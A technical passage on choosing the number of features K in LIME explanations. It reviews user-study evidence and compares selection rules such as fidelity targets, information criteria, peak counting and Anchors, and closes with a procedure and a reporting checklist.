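Ribeiro and colleagues kept K fixed in each of their 2016 experiments with people. In one, crowd workers compared the two newsgroup classifiers described earlier and chose the one they expected to work better in the real world. They saw explanations for six posts, and each explanation had at most six words. Each version of the test had 100 participants. People were good at choosing the better classifier in every version. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and they did better when an algorithm picked posts whose explanations covered a variety of important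 words than when the posts were picked at random.

In the other experiment, ten workers each read explanations of ten posts, with ten words per post, and marked words to delete from the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier for each worker, then repeated this twice with new workers. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average, and the classifiers became more accurate on the outside web pages. Six and ten words were therefore enough for these tasks, though three might have worked as well, or twenty might have worked better. In both experiments the choice of posts made a clear difference, so someone with little time may gain more from well-chosen posts than from longer explanations.

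Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first three, the model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

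People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. This is unsurprising, since they mainly had to add $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. But they followed the model no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following it more closely would have improved their own estimates. People who saw all eight weights did worst in the first two experiments. They were the worst at predicting the model, strayed furthest from it and made the least accurate price estimates. (The researchers had not planned this last analysis in advance.)

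Seeing the weights could also do harm. The model greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, and in the first two experiments people who saw the weights corrected this less than people who didn't. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual layout removed the difference, so the weights had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. That experiment used only the two-feature model, so even two weights can distract people.

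These experiments measure the burden of reading more weights, but not any gain in fidelity. Participants saw the weights of the model that made the predictions, so going from eight features to two lost no fidelity. With LIME, however, a smaller K usually makes the surrogate less faithful.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested a different kind of explanation, a list of if-then rules, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants used the rules to answer questions about meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The lists had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and the analysis of length covered 128 people.

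Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, so ten lines took eight or nine seconds longer than two. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about whether this effect was statistically significant for the meals or for the medicines. People also rated longer lists as harder to use. Length had no significant effect on accuracy, but Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. They also excluded more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions.

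The kind of question mattered more than the explanation's length. Participants took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge whether changing one fact would change an answer than to work out a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. LIME users often ask this kind of question, for example whether a post would still be classified as atheist without the word "Posting". Ten weights may also be harder to use than ten rules, because a reader can skip to the rule that applies but must add up all the weights to reproduce a linear surrogate's output.

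In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) came closest to testing K itself. They based their task on the 2016 task of choosing between classifiers. Their 796 participants compared bar charts for two models of Airbnb prices and chose the model they thought would be more accurate. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and the test listings were all from New York. The charts showed 1 to 19 features, with weights that were random or came from ridge regression, the Lasso or SHAP.

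Dinu and colleagues found no evidence that the number of features mattered. They estimated the effect at 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06). If this is the change in log-odds for each extra feature, the interval is too wide to rule out a large effect. Someone with a 55% chance of choosing correctly with one feature could then have a chance between 42% and 78% with 19. The explanations gave people little help, however many features they showed. People chose correctly 62% of the time with SHAP and 55% with random weights.

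More recent work hasn't settled the matter. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes the evidence from user studies as mixed, because some formats improve people's predictions of a model while others have no effect or make them worse. In *CoAX* (2026), as the number of attributes grew, simulated users understood a wine-quality model less well without feature attributions and better with them. Such simulations depend on assumptions about how people read, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment with people.

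Arguments for short explanations often draw on research on memory. Koriche and colleagues cite Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, and later work that puts the limit at four or five when the items interact. This is only indirect evidence about K, because readers don't have to memorise an explanation that stays on the screen, and the features in a linear surrogate don't interact. What counts as one item also depends on the reader. Lage and colleagues note that CIAFBINSA is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. Someone familiar with newsgroups might likewise read "Posting", "Host" and "NNTP" as one item, the message header.

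The evidence does not identify a single best value of K, but it favours a very short list, perhaps two or three features, when people have to work out the surrogate's output in their heads. Such a tight limit is less justified when they only scan the list for something odd.

### One value for every input

The simplest rule is to use a constant K. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) list several constants from earlier work, including six features for fraud analysts, one or two words in tests for specific shortcuts, and eleven words in a study that set K to a quarter of the average sentence length.

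A constant K works well only if roughly the same number of features matters for every input. In the earlier comparison, where that number varied, K = 2 gave an R² of 0.94 for one input and 0.20 for another. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) adds that too high a K makes explanation methods seem to agree more than they do. In a five-word text, for example, any two four-word lists share at least three words.

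Some researchers make K a fixed share of the text's length, on the assumption that longer texts contain more important words. The resulting explanations can be too long to read. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, used 20% for a reading-comprehension dataset whose texts average 305 words, which allows an average of 61 words per explanation.

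### The bend in the fidelity curve

A user can also plot local R² against K and choose the K where the curve flattens, often called the elbow. This method assumes that a few strong features come first and many weak ones follow.

In the three-feature example, R² is 0, 0.69, 0.94 and 0.97 for K = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Many people would probably stop at K = 2 because the third feature adds so little. A common way to automate the choice is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve of R² against K and take the point furthest above it. Here that gives K = 1, which lies 0.37 above the line, compared with 0.30 for K = 2. But if the curve starts at K = 1 instead of K = 0, the same method gives K = 2. It also gives K = 2 if the input has 17 more features that the black box ignores, because they make the line flatter.

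As shown earlier, the curve has no elbow when all words matter equally, and for text an early bend can simply reflect which words LIME tends to delete together.

### The smallest K that reaches a fidelity target

With a fidelity target, K is the smallest number of features that reaches the target for each input. In the three-feature example, an R² target of 0.9 gives K = 2, a target of 0.97 gives K = 3, and no K reaches 0.99.

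When the surrogate for an input misses the fidelity target even with every feature included, showing them all gives the reader the longest possible list and still falls short. It is better to state that the target wasn't met or to try a surrogate that can represent interactions. Linear surrogates may often miss high targets. In the comparison with neural decision trees described earlier, linear LIME's R² was below 0.9 on all eight datasets.

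Using a target also assumes that the same R² is equally good for every input. If the black box's outputs near an input have a standard deviation of only 0.01, a surrogate with an R² of 0.5 is typically off by about 0.007, which few users would care about. For such inputs, a limit on the absolute error makes more sense.

A fidelity target can determine K only if the kernel width is fixed first. If both can vary, an R² of 0.9 may be reachable with a few features in a tiny neighbourhood or with more features in a wider one, and R² is no basis for choosing between the two explanations. LIMEtree uses a fidelity target to set the depth of a tree, and OptiLIME uses one to set the kernel width.

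### Information criteria and cross-validation

Statisticians often choose the size of a regression with an information criterion, which adds a charge for each feature to a measure of error. With equally weighted samples, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selects the K that minimises

$$n \ln(\text{mean squared error}) + K \ln n$$

where n is the number of samples. The criterion treats the surrogate's error as random noise and the samples as limited. Neither assumption suits LIME. Most of the error usually comes from behaviour that the surrogate can't represent, and the user can generate more samples at will.

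In the three-feature example, the third feature halves the error from 0.005 to 0.0025. With 5,000 samples, this lowers the first term of BIC by about 3,466 and raises the second by 8.5, so BIC selects K = 3. To be included, a feature has to remove only about 0.17% of the remaining error with 5,000 samples, and about 0.02% with 50,000. BIC can therefore remove most of the words that the black box ignores, but the remaining list may still be too long to read, as it may be when K is chosen by the loss on fresh samples.

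*BELLA* (2023) explains predictions with local linear models whose number of features can vary by input. It chooses the Lasso penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to four fifths of the neighbourhood and tests it on the rest. It then refits the selected features with ordinary least squares, much as K-Lasso does.

Cross-validation is more likely to detect overfitting when a neighbourhood contains few data points. On thousands of LIME samples, it would usually select a very small penalty, because shrinking the weights adds error. In the three-feature example, reducing λ from 0.025 to 0 lowers the error from 0.010 to 0.0025, so cross-validation would keep all three features.

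### A different K for each input

Kamp and colleagues let K vary by input in a study of sentence pairs, using six explanation methods, including LIME. They set K to the number of peaks in each text's word weights, where a peak is a word whose weight is above the text's average and higher than the weights of both neighbouring words.

The average K was 4.5 for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, a method based on the model's gradients. Human annotators marked four words on average as important for the correct answer. Compared with a fixed K, the rule mainly improved agreement between two gradient-based methods and the others, and it did not improve on fixed values above five. LIME already agreed relatively well with people at a fixed K. These results concern agreement, so they don't show whether the chosen words reproduce the black box's behaviour.

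The peak rule can drop words that matter, because at most one of two adjacent words, such as "not" and "good", can be a peak. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* notes that rules of this kind also had not explicitly accounted for negative weights.

Chrysostomou and Aletras choose K for each input by querying the black box directly. They rank the words with a method such as LIME, then mask the top word, the top two, and so on up to a preset maximum. They keep the length at which the black box's output differs most from its output for the full text. When they also chose the ranking method and the type of explanation (separate words or one continuous phrase) for each input, masking the selected words lowered the predicted probability more than with fixed settings. Part of this gain is expected, because the procedure selects explanations for a large change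 under masking.

Their rule doesn't necessarily give short explanations. In the three-feature example, masking z₁ lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.4, masking z₂ as well lowers it to 0.2, and masking all three lowers it to 0.1. The change keeps growing, so the rule selects every feature unless it reaches the preset maximum, which the user still has to choose.

*Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (2024) proposes a feature count that doesn't have to be set in advance. The Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features that must be set to reference values, typical of the population, to change the predicted class. Another version starts from the reference. Suppose the three-feature black box approves anyone with a score of at least 0.5, and "off" is the reference value. Switching off z₁ lowers the score to 0.4, so the count is one. This fully answers how the decision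 could change, but it leaves out z₂, which also affects the score.

### Anchors: fixing precision instead of length

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin took a different approach in Anchors, a method they published in 2018. An anchor is a rule, such as "income above 65,000 and debt ratio below 30%", that nearly always leads to the same prediction. The user sets a minimum precision τ, often 0.95, and the rule A must satisfy

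$$P\bigl(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\bigr) \ge \tau$$

Among the rules that meet this requirement, Anchors searches for the one that applies to the most inputs. Each added condition narrows a rule, so the search favours short rules without limiting their length.

Koriche and colleagues write that a method can either fix the number of features and minimise relevance error, as theirs does, or fix the acceptable error and look for the smallest set of features. For a classifier, the precision of a rule is one minus its relevance error.

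The length then depends on the decision. Suppose the three-feature black box approves applicants whose score reaches a cut-off, and all eight combinations of features are equally common. The applicant whose decision is being explained has all three features on, and the required precision is 95%.

| Cut-off for approval | Precision of "z₁ is on" | Shortest rule that meets the target | Share of inputs it covers |
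|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | z₁ is on | 1/2 |
| 0.80 | 50% | z₁ and z₂ are on | 1/4 |
| 0.95 | 25% | All three are on | 1/8 |

A LIME explanation of the score would be the same in all three cases, since the cut-off doesn't affect the score. The anchor suits an applicant who wants to know what secured the approval, but it has no weights, so it doesn't show how much each feature contributed.

An anchor can also become too long to be useful. In Koriche and colleagues' example of the approved loan applicant, raising the precision from 98% to 100% takes six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the applicant's account, instead of two. Finding the smallest set of conditions is computationally hard. For neural networks and decision trees, no known efficient algorithm always comes close to it, so practical methods rely on approximate searches.

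### A workable procedure

For LIME, a limit based on the reader combines well with a fidelity target:

1. Choose the kernel width, a target for R² and a maximum K that suits the reader's task.
2. Fit surrogates for every K up to that maximum on the same samples, with one selection method throughout.
3. Measure R² on fresh samples and take the smallest K that reaches the target.
4. Check whether the first omitted feature is nearly as strong as the last one included. If so, include it too or mention the near-tie.
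5. If no K reaches the target, state this beside the explanation.

With a target of 0.9 and a maximum of three, this gives K = 2 for the three-feature example. The omitted feature has a weight of 0.1, well below the 0.3 of the last one included, so there is no near-tie. For the input with ten equal words and a maximum of six, R² reaches only 0.6, so the explanation needs a warning. The user still has to choose the target and the maximum, and the experiments above don't support any particular values.

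When the target can't be reached, grouping related words into one component may help more than raising K. A single "message header" component could replace three or four separate words, although LIME would need new samples to fit it. Grouping works best when the reader already knows the groups. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, each additional concept readers had to process added about six seconds to the time they took to answer correctly, while an extra line added about one second.

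### What to report with an explanation

The user should publish enough detail for someone else to judge the choice of K. For the three-feature example, this would be:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| K and how it was set | K = 2, the fewest features with an R² of at least 0.9 |
| Kernel width and samples | No kernel; all eight combinations, equally weighted |
| Fidelity on fresh samples | R² = 0.94 (the fit already covers every possible combination) |
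| Outputs at the explained input | Black box 1.00, surrogate 0.90, anchoring gap 0.10 |
| Result at K = 1 | z₁ only; R² = 0.69, gap 0.25 |
| Result at K = 3 | Adds z₃ with a weight of 0.1; R² = 0.97, gap 0.05 |

*On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* calls the predictions of the original model and the surrogate, along with the quality of the fit, "critical information" for analysing a LIME explanation. It also shows the surrogate's intercept, because the weights are offsets from it.

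The checklist by Yao and colleagues also covers how much the explanation changes with the random seed and with small changes to the input, the computing budget, and any known failures. If the user tried several kernel widths, the report should list them all. In *LIME*, Molnar advises trying different kernel settings and checking whether the explanations make sense. This is reasonable for exploration, but it makes it easy to keep only the result that looks right.

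Most of this belongs in a record for auditors and developers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's internals until the user asks for them, since extra detail can distract people from the case in front of them. An applicant may need only the two features, plus a warning if the fit is poor. The results at neighbouring values of K matter more to an auditor. For example, if z₃ is the applicant's sex, as in the earlier loan example, the row for K = 3 shows that the score depends on it.
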